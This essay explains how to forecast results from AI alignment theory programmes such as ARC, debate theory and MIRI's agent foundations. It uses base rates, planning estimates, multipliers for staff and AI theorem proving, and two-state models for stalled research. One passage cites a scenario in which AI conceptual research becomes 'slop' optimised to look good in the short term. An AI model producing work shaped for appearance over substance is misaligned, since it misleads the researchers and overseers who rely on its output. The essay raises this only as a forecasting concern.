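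A forecaster can allow for unknown steps by looking at how a programme's earlier plans changed. Suppose half of those plans turned out to need one more step, and such a step has a 60% chance of success. The forecaster would multiply the current plan's chance of success by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which lowers the invented programme's 34% to 27%.

Surprises can also help, since researchers sometimes find a shortcut or prove something they had not planned to. If a forecasting question accepts any qualifying result, an estimate based on the plan for one theorem may understate the chance that the question resolves yes, even if the probability given to each step is right.

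### Combining the plan with the record

Estimating from its plan gives the invented programme a 34% chance of a result within two years, before any allowance for unknown steps. Estimating from its record gives 63%. One way to combine the two estimates is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), or 0.52 for the plan and 1.70 for the record. Their natural logarithms are −0.66 and 0.53, which average −0.07. Converting this back to a probability gives 48%. With the allowance for unknown steps, the combined estimate would be 44%.

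A simple average of 34% and 63% gives almost the same answer as averaging the log-odds, but the methods differ when one estimate is extreme. For 1% and 50%, the simple average is about 26%, while averaging the log-odds gives 9%. Averaging log-odds therefore gives a lot of influence to estimates near zero, and a forecaster can easily produce such an estimate by mistake when multiplying the probabilities of many steps.

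The two estimates need not have equal weight. The invented programme's chance is 56% if the record gets three-quarters of the weight, and 41% if the plan does. The plan deserves more weight when its steps are few, specific and similar to work the team has already done, or when the record is short or comes from a different team. ARC is a mixed case by these standards. Its growing staff makes its record from the past five years less relevant, but its plan has changed so much since 2024 that the current version may not last either.

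The record deserves more weight when the plan is vague or its authors need it to attract money. Buehler and colleagues note that supporters of large construction projects may deliberately underestimate time and cost in order to win political approval. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Researchers who apply for grants can also be tempted to underestimate time and cost.

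Averaging can also count the same evidence twice. If the forecaster chose the chances for the three steps by looking at the programme's past results, the 34% already reflects part of that record. The plan then adds less new information, which weakens the case for giving it half the weight.

The two estimates must also be for the same event. The 63% is the chance of any qualifying result, so it is too high for the planned theorem. If only two of the programme's four past results were planned, the base-rate formula gives a 43% chance of a planned result within two years. Averaging the log-odds of that figure and the plan-based estimate gives 38% instead of 48%.

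## Adjusting for more researchers and for AI that proves theorems

The formula that turns a programme's record into a probability assumes that results will keep arriving at the old rate. If the team or its tools will differ from what they were over the record, the forecaster should rescale that rate. Suppose results will come m times as fast. The chance that h years pass without one then falls from e^(−λh) to e^(−λmh), which is the same as stretching the forecast period from h years to mh. The chance of at least one result becomes

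1 − (T/(T + mh))^(n+1/2)

The invented programme, with four qualifying results in eight years, had a 63% chance of another within two years. A multiplier of 1.5 makes those two years count as three. The chance of no result is then (8/11)^4.5, or 24%, so the chance of at least one rises to 76%.

The hard part is choosing the multiplier m, because the record may already include part of a change, and it is easy to count that part twice. Suppose the programme had three researchers for its first six years and has had six for the two years since. The team has doubled, but it averaged 3.75 people over the record, so six is only 1.6 times the average. If results rise in proportion to staff, the two-year chance is 78%. If they rise only with the square root of staff, m is about 1.3 and the chance is 71%.

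### Returns to more researchers

Economists have studied whether larger research organisations produce more for each unit of input. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* collects eight such studies, which mostly measure output by papers, citations or patents. Both studies of whole countries found increasing returns, meaning output grows faster than inputs. One found them in more than two-thirds of its sample. The other, which covered economics research, found them in every country except the US.

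Universities show no such pattern. Economics research in the UK had constant returns, while in the Netherlands returns depended on each university's specialisation. Studies that counted teaching as well as research found roughly constant returns at most Australian and English universities, but decreasing returns on average at American ones.

A theory group is much closer in size to a university department than to a country, so constant returns are a reasonable starting point. But the evidence for them is limited. AI Impacts calls its conclusions preliminary, and paper counts can rise because researchers split the same work into more papers. The studies also provide little evidence about what happens when a group grows from five people to 50.

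Adding researchers may only offset the growing difficulty of the work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same trend in every industry they examined. Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes their estimate that research productivity in the US as a whole halves every 13 years.

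At that pace, a team of constant size would slow down. The midpoint of the invented programme's record is four years ago and the midpoint of the forecast period is one year from now, so the adjustment covers five years of decline. This gives a multiplier of 0.5^(5/13), or 0.77, which lowers the two-year chance from 63% to 55%. The adjustment probably overstates the slowdown for theorists. Bloom and colleagues measured the effort behind steady percentage growth, such as repeated doublings of chip density, in which each doubling adds more transistors than the one before. A forecaster who counts theorems doesn't require each one to be bigger than the last.

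### Serial and parallel work

Some research also takes a long time no matter how many people work on it. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares imagines that aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers could split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four trains of thought that would each take 25 years and could not be sped up.

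In this model, 10 people would need 100 years, 20 would need 50, and 40 would need 25. Eighty would still need 25, so a funder who extrapolated from the first two doublings would overestimate the time saved by the third by about 12 years.

Soares invented the numbers to make a point, and nobody knows the real split. He expects the serial part to be mostly theory, because theory depends on having the right concepts. In the worst case, a field has to wait for a new generation that grew up with a half-finished framework and can see past it. One commenter called mathematical and theoretical work "almost uniquely serial among human activities". According to another reply, this changes once somebody has worked out how to do something in principle, because many people can then build on the framework at once.

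A single research programme can include both work that is easy to divide among more researchers and work that isn't. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the search for new mechanistic estimators "extremely parallelizable". One academic could extend the method to transformers, the networks behind chatbots, while another worked on Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The problem of real-world data still requires too much background to give to outsiders, though Winer thinks ARC could separate out parts of it. Working out what to align an AI system to requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the wider field, and few people have both.

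The right multiplier therefore depends on which result is being forecast. If ARC doubled its staff, its next estimator might arrive almost twice as soon, but a definition of "mechanistic" might take as long as before. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff, about eight times as many people as Arb Research counted in debate theory in 2025. A multiplier of eight would be far too high for debate theory, because Resolution will also work on other subjects and the search for rules that defeat obfuscated arguments may be hard to divide among people.

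### What AI proved in 2026

AI could have the same effect as hiring many researchers at once, and in mathematics this happened within a few months. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI announced a counterexample in May 2026 to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. It then announced ten results on 1 August and released hundreds of papers on 6 October.

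The October results came from a new model. OpenAI began training it on 28 August, and by 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's subscription product for difficult questions.

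A forecaster also needs to know how often the model failed. It attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) counts 377 results, which implies a success rate of about 9%. *How OpenAI Beat Math* (Palazzolo) counts 722 papers, which would imply a rate of 18% if each paper solved a separate problem.

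By comparison, a half-life of 100 years gives a conjecture a 7% chance of being solved in ten years. The two figures describe different sets of problems, since OpenAI chose which problems to attempt, and most of the 4,000 were probably less famous than those on Wikipedia's list. But selection alone can't explain the gap between a few hours and ten years.

Success of this kind tends to come in a burst. If a programme had 20 precisely stated problems of similar difficulty, one pass of such a model might solve about two. A second pass would solve fewer, because the easiest problems would already be solved. After that, until a better model arrived, the rate of solutions would depend on how quickly people stated new problems.

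Three later proofs settled much more famous questions.

| Conjecture | Subject | Date of release | Known timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing | How sharply waves can focus | 26 October | Proof on 18 October, computer-checked version a day later |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Limits on the speed-up from quantum computers | Early November | Proof on the third day of a run |
| Riemann hypothesis | The distribution of prime numbers | 20 November | Months of work by a mathematician with AI |

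The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reported that the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof of local smoothing, a problem from 1991. Only eight days passed between that proof and its publication, whereas MIRI published two of its 14 results from 2015 within the year. AI may therefore shorten the delay before publication as well as the research.

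The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took longer and depended more on a person. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the company's model Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in an easier area of mathematics and then steered Claude to another, where combining two ideas looked possible. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Quanta Magazine notes that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise.

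Almost nobody could have predicted the proof from the public record. In August, Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised a known lower bound on a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as not expecting those techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Both assessments may have been right about the techniques, but they were badly misleading about timing, because the proof arrived three months later.

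### Whether the speed-up reaches alignment theory

The best outside estimate of how much AI speeds up research is for AI R&D rather than theoretical alignment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

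METR measured how quickly models improve, not how quickly theorists using them produce results. Its factor of two also applies to tasks with a clear measure of success, which much of alignment theory lacks. The estimate is still useful for a forecast. If models keep improving at the faster pace, theorists will have much better tools at the end of a two-year period than at the start, so a multiplier based on today's models is probably too low for the second year.

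A larger obstacle is that a theorem must be stated before it can be proved. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. The checkers confirmed that the code compiled, its logic was valid and it proved the right statement. They could confirm the last point quickly because Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained the statement, which experts had carefully vetted.

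Alignment theory has few statements like that. A computer can check whether a theorem about mechanistic estimators follows from a definition of "mechanistic", but not whether the definition captures what ARC cares about. ARC doesn't yet have a definition that does, and it has no precise conjecture for mechanistic anomaly detection.

ARC's standard number-theory example assumes that whether one number has an even or odd count of prime factors is unrelated to whether another does. Winer wrote in June that this assumption was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. If he is right, the November proof of the hypothesis establishes the assumption, but it has not brought ARC any closer to defining "mechanistic".

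AI can also invalidate earlier results. OpenAI's release of 26 October included a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that no algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than exhaustive search. Complexity theorists have proved many theorems by assuming it, and those theorems no longer apply to real computation unless somebody can prove them without it. Researchers who rely on other unproved assumptions, as debate theorists sometimes must, run the same risk.

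Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, expects AI to help with some parts of alignment research more than others. *Returning to ARC* considers a scenario in which existing alignment methods have stopped working and researchers need new ones fast. AI would be speeding up everything to some extent, but its conceptual research might still be "slop", optimised to look good in the short term. People might also struggle to understand AI's solutions quickly enough to trust them. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively for technical work, and ARC is hiring an automation lead to build better tools and secure access to models and computing power.

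These positions are consistent if AI is much better at proofs than at concepts. Adding more copies of a model might not fix its weakness at concepts. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams doing the same work are hardly more useful than one, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work and combine the results. Copies of one AI model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies, even if each were as smart as Einstein, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared biases seem especially likely to hinder the search for a definition, which often depends on somebody seeing the problem differently.

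But AI may not stay weak at concepts. Before the autumn of 2026, few people would have predicted that one prompt could settle a research problem. Trammell expects developers to make groups of AI agents more intellectually diverse, and says that researchers have barely studied how well such groups can divide work. A forecaster should therefore give some probability to AI being able to find good definitions within two years.

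### From a faster proof to a multiplier

The records of the three programmes give a rough idea of how much proving matters. Of the 19 results in their main lists, only seven are proofs that answer a question somebody had already asked. The other 12 mostly pose a problem or offer a framework or method. AI that proved theorems instantly, and did nothing else, would have directly affected about a third of the entries.

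For the invented programme, suppose researchers spend 60% of the time between results finding the right definitions and 40% on proofs. If AI makes the proofs six times faster, the next result takes two-thirds as long as it otherwise would (0.6 + 0.4/6), so the multiplier is 1.5. Even if AI made the proofs instant, the multiplier would be only 1.67, because finding the definitions would take as long as before.

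The same arithmetic shows why a forecaster can't multiply the effect of new staff by the effect of AI. Suppose the programme also hires enough people to double the speed of its proofs, but the new staff don't help with definitions. Proofs are then 12 times faster, but the overall multiplier rises only from 1.5 to 1.58, rather than to the 3 a forecaster would get by multiplying 1.5 by 2.

Better evidence would come from alignment theory itself. A research programme could record when it stated each question, when it found a proof and what AI contributed, then compare results from before and after its researchers adopted AI tools. Published papers are a poor substitute for these records. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose help from AI, but some authors hide it, so the real share is probably much higher. A forecaster who relied on disclosures would attribute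 too many recent results to people working without AI.

### Spreading belief over several multipliers

Since nobody knows the right multiplier, the forecaster can weight several possible values, calculate the chance of a result under each, and take the weighted average.

| Multiplier | What could produce it | Weight | Two-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A key researcher leaves, or the remaining problems are much harder | 10% | 41% |
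| 1 | Better tools only make up for harder problems | 40% | 63% |
| 1.5 | AI speeds up proofs but not definitions | 30% | 76% |
| 3 | AI also helps to find definitions | 20% | 92% |

The weighted average of the chances is 71%. Using the weighted average of the multipliers, 1.5, would have given 76%, which is too high because each further increase in the rate of progress adds less to the chance of at least one result. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 3 adds 29 percentage points, while lowering it from 1 to 0.5 takes away 22. A funder who cares about the total number of results can use the average multiplier, since the expected number is proportional to the rate.

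The weights are a matter of judgement, but changing them has a modest effect on the forecast. Swapping the weights on the multipliers 1 and 3, which gives the largest speed-up a 40% chance, raises the forecast from 71% to 76%. Extreme multipliers need more care, because a multiplier of 10 would raise the forecast above 99%, which is hard to justify for a programme that may be working on a false conjecture.

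That possibility is a reason to adjust the plan-based estimate separately. The invented programme's plan had a 34% chance of success. AI could help the plan meet its deadline by shortening the steps, but the plan would still fail if it relied on a false lemma. If the forecaster keeps the 34% and averages its log-odds with those of the new 71%, the combined forecast rises from 48% to 53%. An AI system might also take only days to find a counterexample that ruins the plan, which would leave the programme more time to try something else.

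### When the bar for a result rises

As theorems become easier to prove, judges may stop regarding them as significant. Using data from three large preprint repositories, Kusumegi (2025) found that researchers who use language models produce manuscripts faster, and that familiar signs of quality, such as complex language, have become less reliable. A panel that would have called a new mechanistic estimator important in 2026 might consider it routine in 2028 if AI can produce one overnight.

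A rising standard could cancel the whole speed-up. If AI triples the number of results that meet the 2026 standard, but judges in 2028 accept only a third of them, the multiplier for results that count is 1. If they accept half, it is 1.5. The forecaster should decide in advance whether to use a fixed standard or the judges' standard at the time. To fix the standard, the forecaster can pick a result from before the change, such as ARC's theorem on random networks, and ask whether the new work would have been at least as important when that result appeared.

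The question should also specify whether anyone has to understand the proof. Alpöge tried to write out the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for human readers, but the attempt passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). OpenAI describes its manuscripts of 26 October as "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. But people can also come to understand an AI proof quickly. By mid-October, human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

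For some purposes, an unreadable proof is enough. If a developer needs a guaranteed limit on how often an oversight method fails, a computer-checked theorem provides it, as long as people understand the theorem's statement and agree that it describes the real system. But researchers who need the idea behind the proof for their next step have to wait for an explanation. The funder can ask separately whether a checked proof will be public by the deadline and whether three named experts can explain why it works.

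## Updating the forecast when nothing has been published

A forecast needs revising as time passes, even if nothing is published. Suppose the invented programme, with four qualifying results in eight years, then publishes nothing for three years. In the formula that turns a record into a probability, T grows from 8 to 11 while n stays at 4, so the chance of a result in the next two years falls from 63% to 53%.

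That is a small drop for three years without a qualifying result. The formula allows for a very low rate but gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so it implies that another result will always come eventually. But a research programme can stall, meaning that its present methods will never yield another qualifying result. A forecaster who thinks this is possible needs a model that gives it some probability.

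### A model with two states

In the simplest such model, the programme is either live, with a constant hazard rate of r a year, or stalled, with a hazard rate of zero. When the silence begins, the forecaster thinks the programme is live with probability p. A live programme goes t years without a result with probability e^(−rt), while a stalled one is certain to. The overall chance of t silent years is therefore p·e^(−rt) + 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a silent programme is live is the live programmes' share of that total:

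p·e^(−rt) / (p·e^(−rt) + 1 − p)

For the invented programme, let p be 0.8 and r be 0.5 a year, the average rate in its record. Of 1,000 programmes like it, 800 would be live and 200 stalled. After three years, 179 of the live programmes (22%) and all 200 stalled ones would have produced nothing. Of these 379 programmes, 47% would be live.

A live programme has a 63% chance of producing a result in any two-year period. The probability that the programme is live starts at 0.8, so the initial forecast is 0.8 × 0.63, or 51%. After three years without a publication, that probability falls to 0.47 and the forecast falls to 0.47 × 0.63, or 30%.

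The calculation is easier with odds. At the start, the odds that the programme is live are 4 to 1. Each year without a publication multiplies them by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, so after three such years they are about 0.9 to 1.

### Why the model matters more than the data

The table compares the two-state model with the formula that only re-estimates the rate.

| Silent years | Chance that the programme is live | Two-year chance of a result, two-state model | Two-year chance of a result, re-estimating the rate |
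|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 51% | 63% |
| 1 | 71% | 45% | 59% |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 56% |
| 3 | 47% | 30% | 53% |
| 5 | 25% | 16% | 47% |
| 10 | 3% | 2% | 38% |

After three years without a publication, the two forecasts differ by 23 percentage points. A fourth such year would lower the first forecast by eight points and the second by three. Whether a forecaster thinks the programme can stall therefore affects the forecast much more than another year without a publication would.

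A longer record would not help, because past results show that a programme was once live but not whether its methods can run out. If the programme had produced 40 results in 80 years, its rate would be so well known that the same three years without a published result would lower the second forecast only from 63% to 62%. The two-state forecast would still fall from 51% to 30%.

A lack of publications is also weak evidence about which model is right. Three years without a publication had a 38% chance under the two-state model and a 24% chance under the other. A forecaster who initially gave the two models equal odds would now give the two-state model a 61% chance of being the better one, and the forecast weighted across both models would be 39%.

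Smaller changes to the model also affect the forecast. If a "stalled" programme can still produce a result every ten years on average, the forecast after three silent years is 43% instead of 30%. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) reports that economists have studied this kind of model, in which the unknown rate is either high or low. Re-estimating the live programme's rate within the two-state model lowers the forecast to 26%.

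The starting probability, p, also has a large effect. After three years without a publication, the forecast is 51% if p is 95% and 12% if p is 50%. The best evidence for p is the share of comparable programmes that went on to produce another result, including programmes that closed and that few people remember. Nobody has compiled a list of such programmes for alignment theory, so forecasters should state their value of p and show how the forecast changes with it.

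### How long it takes to tell slow from stalled

A slow programme and a stalled one look the same until a result appears. If a live programme publishes results at random, at a constant average rate of r per year, then t years of silence are e^(rt) times as likely from a stalled programme as from a live one. This ratio reaches 10 to 1 after ln(10)/r years.

| Rate of a live programme | Years until the ratio is 3 to 1 | Years until it is 10 to 1 | Years until it is 100 to 1 |
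|---|---|---|---|
| One result a year | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| One in two years | 2.2 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| One in four years | 4.4 | 9.2 | 18.4 |

If the odds that the programme is live start at 4 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 against it lowers them to 4 to 10, which still leaves a 29% chance that it is live.

ARC has averaged one result a year on its main list since its first, so 2.3 years of silence would be 10 times as likely if the programme had stalled as if it were continuing at that rate. Debate theory, with three results in the eight years since its first, would need about six years of silence to reach the same ratio. Under a stricter bar, which only one of ARC's results in five years meets, ARC would need 11.5 years. A funder who counts only major theorems may therefore have to decide long before silence becomes strong evidence. For a programme that normally produces one result every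 four years, a two-year grant with no results is only 1.6 times as likely if the programme has stalled as if it hasn't.

When a forecaster raises the expected rate of publication because of AI, silence becomes stronger evidence that a programme is no longer live. If the forecaster thinks AI has made the invented programme 1.5 times as fast, the expected rate r rises to 0.75, and three years without a publication lower the chance that the programme is live to 30% instead of 47%. If AI has not sped up the work, the forecaster will give up on a healthy programme too soon.

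### Correcting for publication lag and secrecy

Agent foundations shows how the model can mislead. The programme produced one result a year until 2017, and then nothing on the main list until 2020. At one result a year, three years without a result are 20 times as likely if the programme has stalled as if it is still active. A forecaster who started with an 80% chance that it was active would have lowered that to 17%, but two results appeared in 2020.

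A 17% chance comes up fairly often, so this does not refute the model. But the model did not allow for MIRI's secrecy, which covered much of the gap.

Because of publication lag, the most recent research is not yet visible. Suppose the invented programme had nothing waiting to be written up when the three years began, and each result takes a year to appear. Anything found in the third year would still be unpublished, so three years without a publication count as only two years of evidence. The chance that the programme is live is then 60% instead of 47%. The exact pattern of delays matters little. If delays are random and average a year, with short delays the most common, the three years count as 2.05.

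The correction for publication lag depends on when the forecaster starts counting. If they count from the last manuscript, a constant one-year lag needs no correction, because that manuscript also described year-old work. Three years without a manuscript then mean three years without a discovery, ending a year ago. A stalled programme can also keep publishing while it clears a backlog, so a new paper shows only that the programme was active when it made the discovery.

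Secrecy makes public results less frequent. If a programme releases only half its results, a live programme that finds one every two years will publish one every four. After three silent years, the chance that it is live is then 65%, but the chance of a public result in the next two years is only 26%, compared with 30% for a programme that publishes everything. If results also take a year to be published, the chance that the programme is live rises to 71%. If the programme publishes nothing, silence is no evidence and the chance stays at 80%.

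The forecaster should lower the expected publication rate to account for secrecy only if the programme has become more secretive. If it has always withheld half its results, its past publication rate already reflects that, and halving the rate would count the secrecy twice. Secrecy can also delay publication. When MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy, Nate Soares wrote that caution might require "potentially very long delays" before release.

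Asking MIRI how its unpublished research is going may not give a forecaster a reliable answer. According to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the institute felt in December 2019 that it was making "steady progress" on its private research, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, its leaders had lost most of their hope in the main project.

### Bandits, customers and cured patients

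Economists use the two-state model to study when people should keep trying something that has not yet worked. They call these bandit problems, after the slot machine. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the example of oil companies deciding how much effort to move from an established site to an unexplored one. The new site is either rich, with discoveries arriving at a constant rate λ, or barren, with no discoveries at all.

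Let p now stand for the companies' current belief that the site is rich. While one company explores without success, Bayes' rule lowers p over a short time dt by

λp(1 − p) dt

Dividing by p(1 − p) and integrating over time shows that the log odds fall by λ a year. The odds shrink by a factor of e^(−λt) over t years, as they do for a silent research programme. Because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, p falls fastest when the forecaster is most unsure. The chance that the invented programme is live falls by 9 percentage points in the first silent year and by 12 in the third.

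Keller and colleagues assume that the site is either rich for every company or barren for every company, so every company's failures count equally as evidence that the site is barren. Likewise, if two research groups rely on the same idea, silence from either group is evidence against the idea. If each group would produce a result every two years were the idea sound, three years of silence from both would lower the chance that it is sound from 80% to 17%. With only one group, the chance would fall to 47%. If a team had spent half its time on fundraising, its three silent years would count as one and a half.

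In the model, everyone can see what the others are doing and whether it has worked. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) notes that only a few papers drop this assumption, so the theory is least developed for secretive research. Economists also disagree about whether people should stop as their confidence falls. Keller and colleagues derive a level of belief below which people should give up. But *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) uses a different model and finds that the best search, once started, continues until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed.

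An oil site that is rich stays rich in the bandit model, but a productive research programme can stall later. Marketing researchers faced the same problem with customers who stop buying without telling the company. Schmittlein, Morrison and Colombo (1987), in *Counting Your Customers*, proposed a way to work out how many are still active. Each customer buys at a constant rate r for a while and then drops out for good, with a constant hazard μ. Fader and Hardie (2005), in *A Note on Deriving the Pareto/NBD Model and Related Expressions*, show that, t years after the last purchase, the chance that the customer is still active is

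1 / (1 + (μ/(r + μ)) · (e^((r + μ)t) − 1))

Suppose the invented programme has a 10% yearly hazard of stalling (μ = 0.1). Just after a result, it is certain to be live and has a 58% chance of producing another within two years. After three silent years, the chance that it is still live is 54%, and the chance of a result in the next two years is 32%. This is close to the two-state model's 30%, though here the forecaster chose a hazard of stalling rather than a starting probability.

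The customer model also implies that the same period of silence is stronger evidence of stalling when a programme used to be more productive. With the same hazard of stalling, a programme that used to produce a result every year has a 30% chance of still being active after three silent years, compared with 65% for one that produced a result every four years.

Medical statisticians use the two-state model for patients, some of whom will relapse while others are cured. They call it a cure model. The standard version dates from 1949 and 1952, according to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026). It gives the share of patients who have not relapsed by time t as

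S(t) = (1 − p) + p · S_u(t)

Here p is the share of patients who are not cured, and S_u(t) is the chance that one of them has gone t years without a relapse. If relapses happen at a constant rate, S_u(t) is e^(−rt), and S(t) equals the total in the formula for a silent programme. A cured patient corresponds to a stalled programme, although the first outcome is good and the second is bad.

Doctors can't tell from a patient's survival alone whether the patient is cured or will relapse later. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain that cure models describe the proportions of cured and uncured patients in a population and are not meant to classify individuals. Estimating even these proportions requires long follow-up. Their example is a leukaemia trial in which the event was death, relapse or failure to reach remission. With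 about seven years of data, the survival curve ended in a plateau, with no events for more than a year. When they cut the data off after one year, the curve was still falling.

One test compares the survival of patients who are not cured with the survival of all patients. Follow-up is long enough when survival among the uncured is less than 5% of survival among all patients. For programmes like the invented one, that would take about nine years. Stopping earlier can cause serious errors. One study analysed six cancer trials at two points in time and found that early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

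People who judge a plateau by eye may overestimate how many patients are cured, according to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024). Someone surveying quiet research programmes could make the same mistake. Suppose 20 of 100 programmes have stalled and the other 80 each produce a result every four years on average. After four years, about 49 of the 100 will have produced nothing, and an observer who counted all of them as stalled would report more than twice the true number.

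### When a long past is a good sign

Many people have the opposite intuition, that things that have lasted a long time will continue to last. Ord (2023) illustrates this in *The Lindy Effect* with two books, one in print for three years and the other for 300. Most people would expect the newer one to go out of print first.

The Lindy effect may apply to a research programme's existence, since a group that has kept its funding for 20 years may well keep it for many more. But the forecaster wants to know about results. Applied to the time without published results, the Lindy effect implies that a long gap will probably continue for longer than a short one, which agrees with both models in the table.

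Ord shows that an unknown constant rate is enough to produce the effect, as with the mixture of easy and hard conjectures. Nothing has to become more robust with age. Ord writes, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." Ord also shows that if something might last forever, the chance that it will grows with its age. In the two-state model, for example, the chance that the silence will never end rises from 20% to 53% over three years.

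The simplest version of the rule gives something an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. A three-year silence would have a 40% chance of ending within the next two years. The physicist Richard Gott used similar reasoning to give 95% ranges for how long Broadway plays would run. Of the 44 plays running when his paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within their ranges. The 95% range for a three-year silence would be from four more weeks to 117 more years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that anyone could succeed with ranges that wide, and that a forecaster who knows a relevant time scale should use it. The invented programme has one, since it used to produce a result every two years on average. The Lindy rule is therefore most useful for a new programme with no record and no close comparisons.

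A long search can also be encouraging if it has covered most of the places to look. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked people to imagine looking for a letter that had an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
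|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Suppose someone is searching a desk, one drawer at a time, for a letter that may not be there. Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk, but more likely that it is in the next drawer. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students a problem like this and a similar one about waiting for a bus. Only 12 recognised that the chance of eventual success falls while the chance of success at the next step rises, and nobody calculated all the probabilities in either problem correctly.

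If a theorist has eight equally promising approaches and at most one can work, ruling out four should make the fifth attempt more likely to succeed than the first seemed at the start, even though the programme as a whole becomes less likely to succeed. Under a constant hazard rate, both chances would fall. The argument depends on knowing all the approaches in advance, and probably few theorists could list them, given how much ARC's plan changed between 2024 and 2026.

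## Telling slow work from stalled work

It can take years of silence to tell a slow programme from a stalled one. In the meantime, outsiders can watch whether researchers solve special cases, restate the problem, change their goals or leave. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether such signs can show that a programme has run out of ideas. The best-known test comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos.

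### Lakatos's test and Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, judges a series of theories instead of a single one. The theories in a series share a hard core of assumptions, and supporters protect this core by adjusting other assumptions when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, the core was the laws of motion and gravitation. If a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unknown planet pulling on it.

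Lakatos saw nothing wrong with adjusting a theory in this way, because every theory faces some evidence it cannot explain. He called a programme progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of these predictions come true. Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return 72 years later. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only explain facts after they are known, or if their new predictions keep failing.

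Theorems don't predict observable events such as the return of a comet, so Lakatos's test needs adapting for theoretical work. He seems to have had the idea while studying something close to mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). This was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. The attempt raised smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still. Carnap solved some of them, so the programme looked active, but it ended up producing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos did not mind researchers solving a different problem from the one they started with, as long as the new one was more interesting. He objected to programmes that solve only problems their own work created. A forecaster can check for this by asking whether anyone outside the programme wanted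 the answer.

Lakatos admitted that one can be wise "only after the event", since a degenerating programme may recover. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Paul Feyerabend objected that a test for degeneration is a "verbal ornament" without a time limit, because nobody knows when to apply it, but that if a limit is set, a supporter can always ask why the critics will not wait a little longer.

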